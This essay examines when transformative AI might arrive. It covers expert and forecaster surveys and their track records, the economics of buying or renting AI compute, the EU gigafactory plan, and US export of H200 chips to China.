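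The institute has had to correct one of its headline results. In an early survey it asked what share of the panel would describe progress as "rapid" at the end of 2030, then mistakenly reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. If everyone were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", the average answer would still be 23%, but the chance of a majority choosing it would be zero. The institute revised both the report and *Introducing LEAP* after critics pointed this out.

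### AI safety leaders and Metaculus

People who work on AI risk give earlier dates. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* collected answers in February 2026 from 59 people attending a summit on existential risk. It defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, doing them better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers adopt it. The median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. The middle half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and the full range was 2027 to 2045. Among the 48 who also gave a date for a 25% chance, the median was 2030.

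In the survey, 73% of respondents thought AGI was at least as likely as not to arrive by 2035, which is different from a 73% probability that it will. The narrow range is also misleading because it reflects only how much respondents' medians differ, not how unsure each respondent is.

Selection probably makes the dates earlier, because someone who thinks AGI is far away is less likely to make a career of AI safety or be invited to such a summit. One commenter guessed that the people invited represent only about 30% of thinking in the field. The definition makes the dates later, because it includes manual jobs. One respondent would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer work alone.

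Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to contribute, has two long-running AGI questions. The stricter one requires a single system to pass a two-hour Turing test against expert questioners and assemble a complicated model car. It must also average 90% on a broad set of exam questions and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. The weaker question drops the model car and combines an easier Turing test with a language puzzle, a school mathematics exam and an old Atari game. An AI that could run a research laboratory but couldn't control a robot arm would fail the stricter test. A system could also pass it and still be too unreliable to replace many workers.

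The average forecast on Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about five over five years, according to a graph that Ord reproduces. The machine-written Longterm Wiki gives Metaculus's figures as 25% by 2027 and 50% by 2031, but it doesn't date them, and they are probably old.

### Heads of AI companies

Company leaders rarely publish probabilities. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything was most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. A month later he said it could arrive in those years and would almost certainly arrive no later than 2030. *AI 2027* noted in April 2025 that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years.

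More recently, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July. It says that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, but gives no date. The statement was written to ask the US government to support tools for slowing development. Signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

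These people have the advantage of seeing models before the public does, but they also need investors to believe that powerful AI is near. Their record depends on how strictly it is graded. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five bold predictions by September and marked four as missed. Three of those came from company heads. Amodei's was about AI writing 90% of code, Elon Musk's was about AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's was about AI agents joining the workforce that year. Todd is more lenient, finding that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took between six and 18 months. A prediction that comes true a year late counts as a miss in the ledger, but it is still quite accurate for planning a chip factory.

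Some forecasts are too vague to score. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" without defining the term. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* found that most respondents expect "AGI-like" systems within a few years. That is useful evidence of the mood among officials, but "AGI-like" could describe anything from today's models to TED-AI.

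### The forecasts side by side

An empty cell means that the source gives no figure for that date.

| Source | Date | Milestone | By end of 2027 | By end of 2035 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 10% | | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | All occupations automatable | | | 2116 |
| AI Impacts survey, in Todd | December 2024 | AI solves a famous open mathematical problem | | | About 2054 |
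| Metaculus, in Longterm Wiki | Undated, probably old | AGI | 25% | | 2031 |
| Kokotajlo, in Forethought | Early 2026 | TED-AI | About 10% | | 2030 |
| *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* | February 2026 | Over 90% of 2025 jobs automatable | | | 2033 |
| Ord, in Forethought | March 2026 | Transformative AI | | | 2038 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | | | 2050, if before 2100 |
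| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | | | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Halstead, AI Futures Project | August 2026, since revised | Automated Coder | | 80% (by January 2035) | |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | TED-AI, with no deliberate slowdown | 35–65% | | |

The 2035 column is nearly empty because most surveys publish the year that matches a given probability, such as 50%. Policymakers usually need the probability for a given year. The medians span almost 90 years, but much of that spread comes from differences in the milestones being forecast. Kokotajlo's 2030 and the expert panel's 2050, for example, are for different milestones, so the 20-year gap doesn't measure disagreement about the same event.

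### How forecasters did on 2025

No forecaster has a track record on AGI itself, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes. But several groups made predictions for 2025 and 2026 that others can now check.

The research group Epoch AI analysed forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Most found the survey through a newsletter or social media, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They were good at predicting scores on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare AI models. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best AI scored 40.7%. The forecasters were slightly too optimistic about a coding benchmark (they predicted 88% and the best score was 80.9%) and much too pessimistic about a cybersecurity benchmark (62% against 82%). Some had thought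 that companies would avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores because these could draw scrutiny.

Their forecasts of AI's real-world effects were worse. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that would have given only $19.2 billion. The forecasters also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

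The LEAP panel, whose members expect AGI later, more consistently underestimated the pace of AI progress. In August 2025 Todd, a panel member, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most of the panel's, but AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts predicted how well AI would do on a coding benchmark in 2030, and AI reached that level soon after the survey closed.

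Something similar happened to the spring 2026 forecasts. The median expert predicted that AI would complete 3.4-hour coding tasks with 80% success by the end of the year. Three days before the survey closed, METR reported a model that managed 3.1 hours.

Todd ranks superforecasters and the public as the least accurate over 18 months, with AI experts somewhat better and company leaders slightly too optimistic. But he adds that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Those who expected slower progress underestimated what AI can do in tests, but so far they have been right about the wider economy, which is closer to what most definitions of transformative AI describe.

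### Ord's case for a broad distribution

Given this disagreement, Ord argues in his essay for Forethought that everyone should hold "broad timelines" instead of trying to pick the right forecast. He gives two reasons.

Well-informed people have disagreed about timelines for years. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work, while Amodei thought something similar almost certain by 2030. Anyone with a narrow forecast has to believe that equally capable people who disagree are very unlikely to be right. Some of those people also come from other fields, and no single person is well placed to judge their evidence.

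His other reason is that individual forecasts are already wide. Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, yet the 80% interval in his early-2026 forecast for TED-AI spanned more than 20 years. Ord also looked at leading forecasts that Epoch AI compiled in 2023, and every 80% interval spanned at least 50 years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives some support to both reasons. About half the variation in its forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts.

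Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to 100 years after March 2026. He thinks a policymaker who heard the full forecast would conclude that experts have no idea when AI will arrive. He admits that this understates the information in the forecast, but he prefers that to giving a single year, which most people would take as accurate to within a year or so.

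A broad forecast also explains some apparent disagreements. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as the following year. Someone who gives that a 10% chance could agree with the report and still think ten years is more likely.

### Should every expert count equally?

When experts disagree, averaging their probabilities is better than averaging their dates. If one expert's median is 2028 and another's is 2050, the average date is 2039, which both may consider unlikely. Averaging their probabilities keeps a substantial chance around each date. Ord suggests doing this with the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra, whose curves all had the same shape but were stretched differently.

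A better track record would be a reason to give a forecaster more weight, but records so far do little to distinguish forecasters. Among Epoch AI's 421 respondents, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 did only slightly worse than those who expected them later, and the difference could be due to chance. Predicting benchmark scores is also a different skill from knowing what the scores mean. Erdil and Lifland disagree less about how fast scores will rise than about whether high scores mean AI is close to replacing workers, which benchmark forecasts can't settle.

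Todd's longer comparison favours people who expected fast progress. It justifies moving the slowest forecasts somewhat earlier, since the panel has repeatedly made the same kind of error. But 18 months of unusually rapid improvement would make fast forecasters look accurate even if a slowdown were coming.

Newer evidence is a stronger reason to weight the forecasts unequally. Ord published his forecast in March 2026 and the expert panel answered by mid-May, so neither could consider METR's October study of Anthropic. Some of the gap between their forecasts and the AI Futures Project's is therefore due to timing rather than disagreement. Averaging old forecasts with new ones treats people as disagreeing when they may since have changed their minds. Nearly every group has also moved its forecast earlier. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five types of expert and found that all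 had shortened their forecasts in recent years.

Using only the latest forecast would still be a mistake. FutureSearch has tracked changes in Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts, which reversed direction between 2025 and 2026. Forecasts that have moved by years in both directions could move that much again, so the current one should have a wide interval. The November forecast also relies heavily on evidence from a single company.

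Ord's argument therefore still holds, but the weights should change. Recent forecasts should count for more than old ones, and forecasters with good records for slightly more than those with poor ones, but neither reason justifies giving no weight to those who expect AI to arrive later. Forecasters should also all answer the same question before their answers are averaged, which almost never happens.

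### The odds for the three windows

Most of these sources imply a small probability of arrival by the end of 2027. Ord doesn't reach 10% until around 2029, so he gives less than 10% for 2027. The typical AI safety leader gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2030, and less for earlier years. The AI Futures Project's estimate of 35% to 65% is much higher, but it is for TED-AI, which could exist for some time before the world changes as much as Ord's definition requires.

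Forecasts for 2028 to 2035 must be inferred from neighbouring dates. Kokotajlo's early-2026 figures for presidential terms add up to 63% by January 2033 and 76% by January 2037. Subtracting 10% for the early window leaves 53% to 66% for the middle one. Ord gives about 20% to the first five years and 50% to arrival by 2038, which suggests roughly 40% by the end of 2035 and at least 30% within the middle window. The expert panel gives less than 20% to the two windows combined.

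The late window therefore has a probability of between 24% and 37% in Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, about 60% in Ord's and more than 80% in the panel's. In November, even the most confident member of the AI Futures Project gave a 35% chance that TED-AI would not arrive by the end of 2027.

The choice between the quick and slow measures in the earlier example then depends on how far a planner trusts the AI Futures Project. The quick measure became the better choice when the probability for the early window reached about 32%. If the project's probability is 50%, the middle of its range, and everyone else's is 5%, the planner would have to give the project about 60% of the total weight to favor the quick measure. Allowing for a 20% chance of a deliberate slowdown, as before, cuts the project's figure to 40% and raises the required weight to about 77%.

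The value of effort if AI arrives early affects the choice of measure more than any survey does. If that effort counts double, the probability of early arrival needed to favour the quick measure falls to about 19%. Without a slowdown, giving the AI Futures Project's forecast a third of the weight would then be enough to favour the quick measure.

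## Computing hardware bought today

Buying computing hardware works much like the quick measure in the earlier example, taking effect within months and then fading. A data centre with space and power available can have new chips running within weeks or months. But the world's supply of AI chips is growing so fast that any one batch soon becomes a small part of it, and most cloud companies write chips off within six years. The purchase is therefore worth far more if AI arrives in 2027 than if it arrives in 2035. How much more depends on how fast the supply grows and how long old chips stay useful.

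### A shrinking share of the world's compute

Compute is the computing power available to train, run and experiment with AI. Analysts often count it in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, the chip that led the building boom of 2023. If the world's total grows by the same factor every year, then:

today's stock as a share of the future stock = surviving fraction of today's chips ÷ (annual growth factor)^years

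If an owner buys no more hardware, its share of the world's compute shrinks by the same factor as the total grows. A government with 3% of the world's compute at the end of 2026 would have 1% a year later if the total tripled. The table also starts from the end of 2026.

| End of | Years | Growth of 3x a year | 2.3x a year | 1.5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 | 33% | 43% | 67% |
| 2029 | 3 | 3.7% | 8.2% | 30% |
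| 2031 | 5 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 13% |
| 2035, if nobody retires chips | 9 | 0.005% | 0.06% | 2.6% |
| 2035, if chips last five or six years | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Chip retirement matters most when the world's computing capacity grows slowly. Chips retired after six years would by then supply only 0.1% of that capacity if it grew 3x a year, but about 9% if it grew 1.5x a year.

The 3x column matches 2025, when the world's stock tripled to about 20 million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The 2.3x column is close to the 2.2x that spending trends imply. The largest cloud companies were raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and chips have historically delivered about 30% more computing power per dollar each year (1.7 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2). The 1.5x column represents a sharp slowdown.

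In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *AI chips* that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total stock will eventually do so too. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) summarises an earlier estimate of 3.3x a year, which covered the period since 2022 and so included 2023, when additions grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI also sees hints of a further slowdown, but these aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

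If the world's compute tripled every year for nine years, it would grow almost 20,000-fold. Annual spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion in 2026, or nearly 1% of the world's economic output, and Epoch AI doubts that such growth can last unless AI transforms the economy. Annual tripling is therefore a strange assumption if transformative AI arrives only in 2035, because it would not exist in the meantime to pay for the growth. More plausibly, compute might grow 2.5-fold a year for three years and 1.5-fold a year for the next six. Today's chips would then make up about 0.6% of the total at the end of 2035 if they were all still running.

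Counting raw operations also overstates how useful old chips are, because running AI agents depends heavily on memory and on fast connections between chips, and newer hardware has improved in both. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6x in a year while its compute grew 2.6x. At those rates, today's chips would provide 38% of the world's compute a year from now but only 22% of its capacity to run agents.

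The two forecasters in the earlier example considered arrival after one, five and 14 years. At 2.3x growth, the early-leaning forecaster expects today's chips to supply about 22% of the world's compute at arrival, and the late-leaning one expects 2%. About two thirds of that 2% comes from the 3% chance the late-leaning forecaster gives to arrival in one year.

Share of total compute is the right measure for a company racing its rivals or a government that wants influence over those companies, but a poor one for a safety laboratory that needs enough compute for a particular experiment. The amount the experiment needs does not rise when others buy more chips.

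### What an old chip is worth

Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, explained in a March 2026 interview why people in the industry disagree about how fast chips lose value (*Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*). He estimates that an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour over five years, including the building, network, staff and spare parts. An owner who can charge $2 an hour for all five years makes a healthy profit.

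Pessimists expect newer chips to undercut that price. About every two years, Nvidia triples or quadruples performance while raising the price by 50% to 100%. By this reasoning, an H100 that rented for $2 in 2024 should rent for $1 in 2026, once Blackwell chips are plentiful, and $0.70 in 2027, once Rubin chips are plentiful too. An owner who charged $2 for two years, $1 for one year and $0.70 for two years would average $1.28 and lose money.

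In March 2026, however, AI companies were signing two- and three-year contracts for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour. Patel says the pessimists assume customers can always buy the newer chip instead. When manufacturers can't make enough newer chips, the rent depends on how much revenue customers can get from the old chip, which rises as models improve. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 is more capable and cheaper to run than GPT-4, so the same H100 produces more and better text than it did three years earlier.

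Both conditions must hold for an H100 to keep its value. If factories catch up with demand, customers will again compare an H100 with a new chip, and the pessimists' prices will become reasonable. If models stop improving, or competition forces AI companies to sell their output cheaply, an H100 will earn less even if chips remain scarce.

Company accounts reflect the same uncertainty. According to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025), Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the chip-rental company CoreWeave spread the cost of their servers over six years. Among smaller firms, Lambda uses five years and Nebius four. According to Patel, the investor Michael Burry thinks the true figure is three years or less. SiliconANGLE expects the industry to settle on five, because chips can move from training models to serving users and then to less urgent work. Many of the companies it covers are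 its sponsors or clients, so it has some reason to take their side.

Whether a chip's useful life is three years or six hardly matters if AI arrives in 2027 or 2035. On all of these estimates, a chip installed in late 2026 will be running in 2027 and written off by 2035. The difference matters if AI arrives between 2030 and 2032.

### Rents in 2026

H100 rental prices have risen further since March. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives contract prices for 2023 and 2024, the website Parameter reports a low point in October 2025, and EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares two measures from October 2026.

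| Date | H100 rent per hour | Type of price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About $3 | One-year contracts | Epoch AI |
| 2024 | Just over $2 | One-year contracts | Epoch AI |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | Rental rate | Parameter |
| Spring 2026 | $2.35 | Rental rate | Parameter |
| March 2026 | Up to $2.40 | Two- to three-year contracts | Patel |
| October 2026 | $2.74 | Actual transactions | EconoTimes |
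| October 2026 | $3.53 | Median advertised price | EconoTimes |

The trend is approximate because the rows mix contract lengths and methods. Still, the transaction price in October 2026 was almost twice the cost of owning the chip and nearly four times the price pessimists expected for 2027.

Rents for newer chips rose faster. Renting a Blackwell B200 at short notice cost 28% more in November than in May, according to figures from the price tracker Silicon Data in TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. Prices rose 22% for 12-month contracts and 14% for 24-month ones. The smaller increases on longer contracts suggest that customers expect the shortage to ease somewhat.

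The chip shortage may already be easing. On November 30, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. The same day, Parekh (2026) wrote in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* that Anthropic was handing back chips and that SpaceX had cut the rent on its Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11.

Companies that track rents across the market have not seen a general fall. Сизов (2026) reports in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* that the tracking firm Ornn saw one small drop, when new American rules stopped Chinese customers from using advanced chips remotely. Ornn's B200 price was $8.92 in early December, up from $6.38 three months earlier. SpaceX had been charging far more, and even its reduced price seems to be above Ornn's figure, so its cut is weak evidence that rents are falling generally.

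The falling price of AI output is a bigger worry for chip owners. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that chip rents rose in 2026 while the price of AI output plunged because of cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Usage surged, but spending growth slowed sharply, most among the heaviest users. Rents can't keep rising for long if the price of output keeps falling, unless each chip produces much more of it.

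### What outlasts the chips

Hardware bought now could affect an arrival in the 2030s mainly through the revenue it earns. In an August 2026 interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Patel put the cost of compute at $10 million to $15 million a year per megawatt of capacity. Anthropic had earned as much as $50 million from a megawatt, and could spend the profit on training better models.

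A company whose compute grows as fast as the world's total keeps its share even after its first chips are scrapped. OpenAI's compute grew faster than that, at about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's tripled, their share would double in two and a half years. Patel expects them to control most of the world's usable compute by the end of 2028, but he adds that they would have to pay much higher prices for it and that regulation could hold back their revenue. Much of their growth so far also came from investors' money rather than profit. A public cluster that lends its chips to researchers for free doesn't grow this way.

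Chips also produce models and research results that outlast them. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have contributed more than added compute to the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. He discloses that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that outsiders had usually overestimated the number. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

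Researchers need compute to find better algorithms, and an idea tested on chips in 2027 can make later chips more productive, including those running in 2035. But rivals copy ideas or find them independently, so the discoverer's advantage may not last long. This hurts a company seeking a lead, but it suits a safety laboratory, which wants everyone to use its results.

Buildings and grid connections last longer than chips, and their owners can install new chips in them. Patel says that new chips deliver three to five times the performance per watt of the previous generation. If an owner replaced the chips every two years and performance per watt tripled each time, a site with a fixed power supply would have 81 times its original compute after nine years and four replacements. If the world's total compute grew 2.3x a year, the site would keep about 4.5% of its original share, compared with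 0.06% if the owner never replaced the chips. The owner would have to pay for each new set of chips.

Large companies already spend heavily on what they will need in later years. In March Patel estimated Google's capital spending for 2026 at $180 billion, much of it for deposits on power turbines for 2028 and 2029, data centre construction for 2027 and advance payments for electricity. A place in a supplier's queue can itself become valuable, and some buyers have ordered turbines to resell them. Patel thinks anyone who could persuade the Dutch company ASML to sell them one of its most advanced chipmaking machines for $400 million could later resell it for more than $1 billion.

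### Europe's AI gigafactories

The European Union's plan for "AI gigafactories", large data centres for developing AI, shows how much a public programme depends on its opening date. On July 30, 2026, the European Commission invited firms to bid for seven sites, each with at least 100,000 leading chips. The plan combines €10 billion of public money with a hoped-for €20 billion from private investors (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). The public share includes matching funds from member states (Telecompaper, *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*). *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) puts firm commitments at only about €1 billion.

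If each of the seven sites installed 100,000 chips like Nvidia's GB200, which Epoch AI counts as about 2.5 H100s, together they would have nearly 1.8 million H100 equivalents. That is slightly more than OpenAI alone used at the end of 2025. If the world's total grows 2.5x a year from its level at the end of 2025, the sites' share would be 1.4% at the end of 2027, 0.6% at the end of 2028 and 0.09% at the end of 2030. Later sites could install better chips. If every chip were three times as powerful, the 2028 share would be 1.7%.

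Firms only began bidding in the summer of 2026, and the winners still have to build the sites, so the programme can do little if the critical year is 2027. If it is 2035, the first chips will no longer be in use, but the buildings, the power supply and whatever European companies and researchers have learned will remain. The EU would therefore need a budget for replacing the chips as well as for buying the first ones.

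Kaplan's disclosure also casts doubt on whether chips are what Europe lacks most. Even at a fifth of its theoretical peak speed, a single site could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. That would be enough for the final training run of most Claude models from 2026, but developing such a model also requires earlier experiments and technical know-how. McNeil notes that the French company Mistral, which already runs one of the EU's largest AI data centres, has not kept pace with its American and Chinese rivals.

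Renting would give Europe compute sooner, but it would be expensive. The seven sites' chips would need about 1.5 gigawatts. At Patel's $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, renting that much would cost $15 billion to $22 billion a year, so the programme's €30 billion (about $34 billion) would last roughly two years. Finding that much capacity at once would also be hard. A chip-rental executive quoted by Сизов estimates that the new limits on Chinese customers might free up about one gigawatt across the entire market.

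The Commission's main argument for building gigafactories is independence. European officials fear that foreign governments could use access to technology as a weapon, and renting from American cloud companies would leave that risk in place. Gigafactories would remove only part of it, because the chips would still be American. The US government could not easily take back chips already in Europe, but it could block the sale of replacements.

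### Buying, renting or waiting

For the same money, a buyer can own one H100 for five years at $1.40 an hour or rent 2.6 of them for one year at the October price of $2.74 an hour. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving by 30% a year, a buyer with a fixed budget can get more compute by waiting. The table shows what the same money provides, with one chip bought now counted as 1. It ignores interest and assumes that chips last five years.

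| Choice | Compute in 2027 | Compute in 2030 | Compute in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy now | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rent for 2027 only | 2.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy in late 2029 | 0 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Buy in late 2034 | 0 | 0 | 8.2 |

Renting for 2027 is better than buying now if more than 39% of the probability that AI arrives between 2027 and 2031 falls in 2027. A forecaster who gives 50% to 2027 and 25% to the next four years combined should rent. Ord, who gives about 20% to the first five years and only a small part of that to 2027, should prefer to buy if those are the only choices. A renter can also renew each year, but has to find the money again and pay whatever the rent is by then.

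The last row of the table suggests that a buyer who expects AI in 2035 should keep the money for now, but waiting is less advantageous if the buyer wants influence. If everyone else's spending grew by even 20% a year until late 2034, the same money would then buy less than a quarter of the share of new chips that it buys today.

Prices in the critical year could also be much higher than the steady 30% improvement implies. An H100 that could do office work worth $100,000 a year might rent for up to $11 an hour, about four times the October rent. If rents rose that high, money saved for that year would buy about a quarter as much computing as planned.

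Recent experience supports both early commitment and caution. OpenAI signed large five-year contracts early, while Anthropic deliberately ordered less than it might need to avoid risking bankruptcy. When Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in early 2026, the company had to use suppliers it would previously have avoided and pay more for capacity at short notice. By November it was returning chips, which a company with only five-year contracts might have found harder.

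An option to buy later could combine some of the advantages of buying now and waiting. A government could secure a site and a grid connection now, and pay a supplier for the right to buy a set amount of compute at an agreed price in, say, 2031. This would cost much less than buying the chips today, and it would protect the government against a sudden rise in rents. Some companies already pay for similar protection. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that they were paying more than the current short-term rate for long contracts, just to be sure of getting the hardware.

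An option is risky because the supplier has to honour it when compute is most valuable. Patel wonders whether Google, Meta or Amazon would sell most of their compute to AI companies at any price, and a supplier that reluctant might pay a penalty rather than deliver. A government that expects AI soon and doubts its suppliers has a reason to own some chips within its borders, even though renting would give it more compute for the money in 2027.

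## Selling AI chips to China

A government that wants a larger share of the world's compute can buy more for itself or limit what a rival buys. Since 2022 the United States has used export controls to restrict sales to China of AI chips and the machines that make them. It relaxed these limits sharply in December 2025, when President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip with the same raw speed as the H100 but more memory. A year later, few H200s had entered mainland China, and Nvidia had stopped shipping them.

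People who expect advanced AI soon tend to call the sales reckless, because the chips could be in use when it arrives. People who expect it later worry more that refusing to sell would strengthen Nvidia's Chinese competitors. Both arguments are weaker than they look, partly because the Chinese government has refused most of the chips.

### From the 2022 controls to the H200

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) cites the historian Chris Miller, who says the US began restricting chip exports to China because its National Security Council concluded in 2022 that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. Many experts then believed that models would keep improving as long as developers added data, parameters and computing power. The Biden administration tightened the controls in 2023, and in January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule,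 a worldwide licensing system. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

Policy has changed direction quickly since then. In April 2025 the government stopped exports of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to meet the American limits. It reversed the decision three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). The H200 decision followed in December, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to review applications one by one.

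The licences capped exports to China at 50% of the amount sold to American customers and required sellers to check their customers to prevent military use. The government also took 25% of the price as a tariff, so chips made in Taiwan had to enter the United States before going on to China. Some commentators consider the charge an illegal licence fee.

The generous volume cap would let China buy one chip for every two that American customers bought, while some supporters of export controls want to keep a ten-to-one American advantage in compute. The cap mattered less in practice because American companies were already moving to Nvidia's newer, faster Blackwell chips, which the decision did not cover.

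### What China received

Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved the export of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to send. These figures come from Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), which draws on records a congressional committee released in November. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

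Far fewer chips arrived. In July Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of the chips licensed for each company had to stay outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Around 600,000 more were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports.

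On November 17 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping the chips and had no current plans to resume. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that she gave no reason. Her predecessor, Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned the week before amid allegations about his relationship with a suspected Chinese spy.

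Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on October 25. If those sales included all of the estimated 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, the price would be only $4,000 each, far below what such chips cost. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of them as sales, or the estimate may be too high.

The day before Kress spoke, the Commerce Department announced a rule on another way Chinese companies had been using American chips, which was to rent them in data centres abroad. Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that it knows will provide significant compute to companies with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold in the government's unit of chip performance, and it works out at roughly 760 H100s. The rule took effect on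 November 19, and data centres that already served such customers had 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there would pass chips on.

### How many months of growth the chips are worth

If the world's compute grew 2.5-fold in 2026, from about 20 million H100 equivalents to about 50 million now, the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be 1.2% of it. All the chips Washington approved would be about 1.8%, and the 3.4 million that companies asked for would be nearly 7%.

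What matters more for a race is how much the chips would add to the compute that China already has. The gain can be expressed as time:

months gained = 12 × log(1 + new chips ÷ existing stock) ÷ log(annual growth factor)

The table assumes that China's compute also grows 2.5-fold a year and shows results for three possible Chinese shares of the world's total. It counts every chip as one H100, which overstates the chips' combined compute if some of the approved AMD chips are weaker.

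| China's share of world compute | 600,000 chips in Hong Kong | 880,000 chips approved | 3.4 million chips requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 months | 4 months | 11 months |
| 10% | 1.5 months | 2 months | 7 months |
| 15% | 1 month | 1.5 months | 5 months |

Each new chip helps China more when its existing stock is smaller. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, so they have more compute than the chips inside China provide. The true gain is therefore closer to the lower rows than a count of chips in China would suggest.

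A month of compute growth produces less than a month of AI progress. Kaplan disclosed that better algorithms have contributed more to progress than added compute, which implies that seven months of compute growth might produce about three months of progress. The buyer could gain somewhat more than that, because extra compute also helps researchers find better algorithms.

The gain from a single batch also shrinks over time. If China has 10% of the world's compute, the chips in Hong Kong would add 12% to its stock today, but only 5% to what it would otherwise have by the end of 2027 and 2% by the end of 2028. Selling every year would keep the gain from shrinking, so the decision about policy matters more than the decision about any one shipment.

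### If AI arrives soon

The case for tight controls depends on how soon the chips would affect Chinese AI. A Chinese company might need six to 12 months to buy and install new chips, and another six to 18 months to develop a model with them. Chips sold now could therefore start to affect new Chinese models between about the end of 2027 and the middle of 2029, though companies can use them sooner to run existing models.

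A lead of a few months could be decisive in that period if takeoff is as fast as in some of the AI Futures Project's simulations. While the leading country's AI is improving itself, a small delay for the follower could become a large gap in ability. A lead longer than today's six months or so would also let American companies slow down to work on safety without falling behind.

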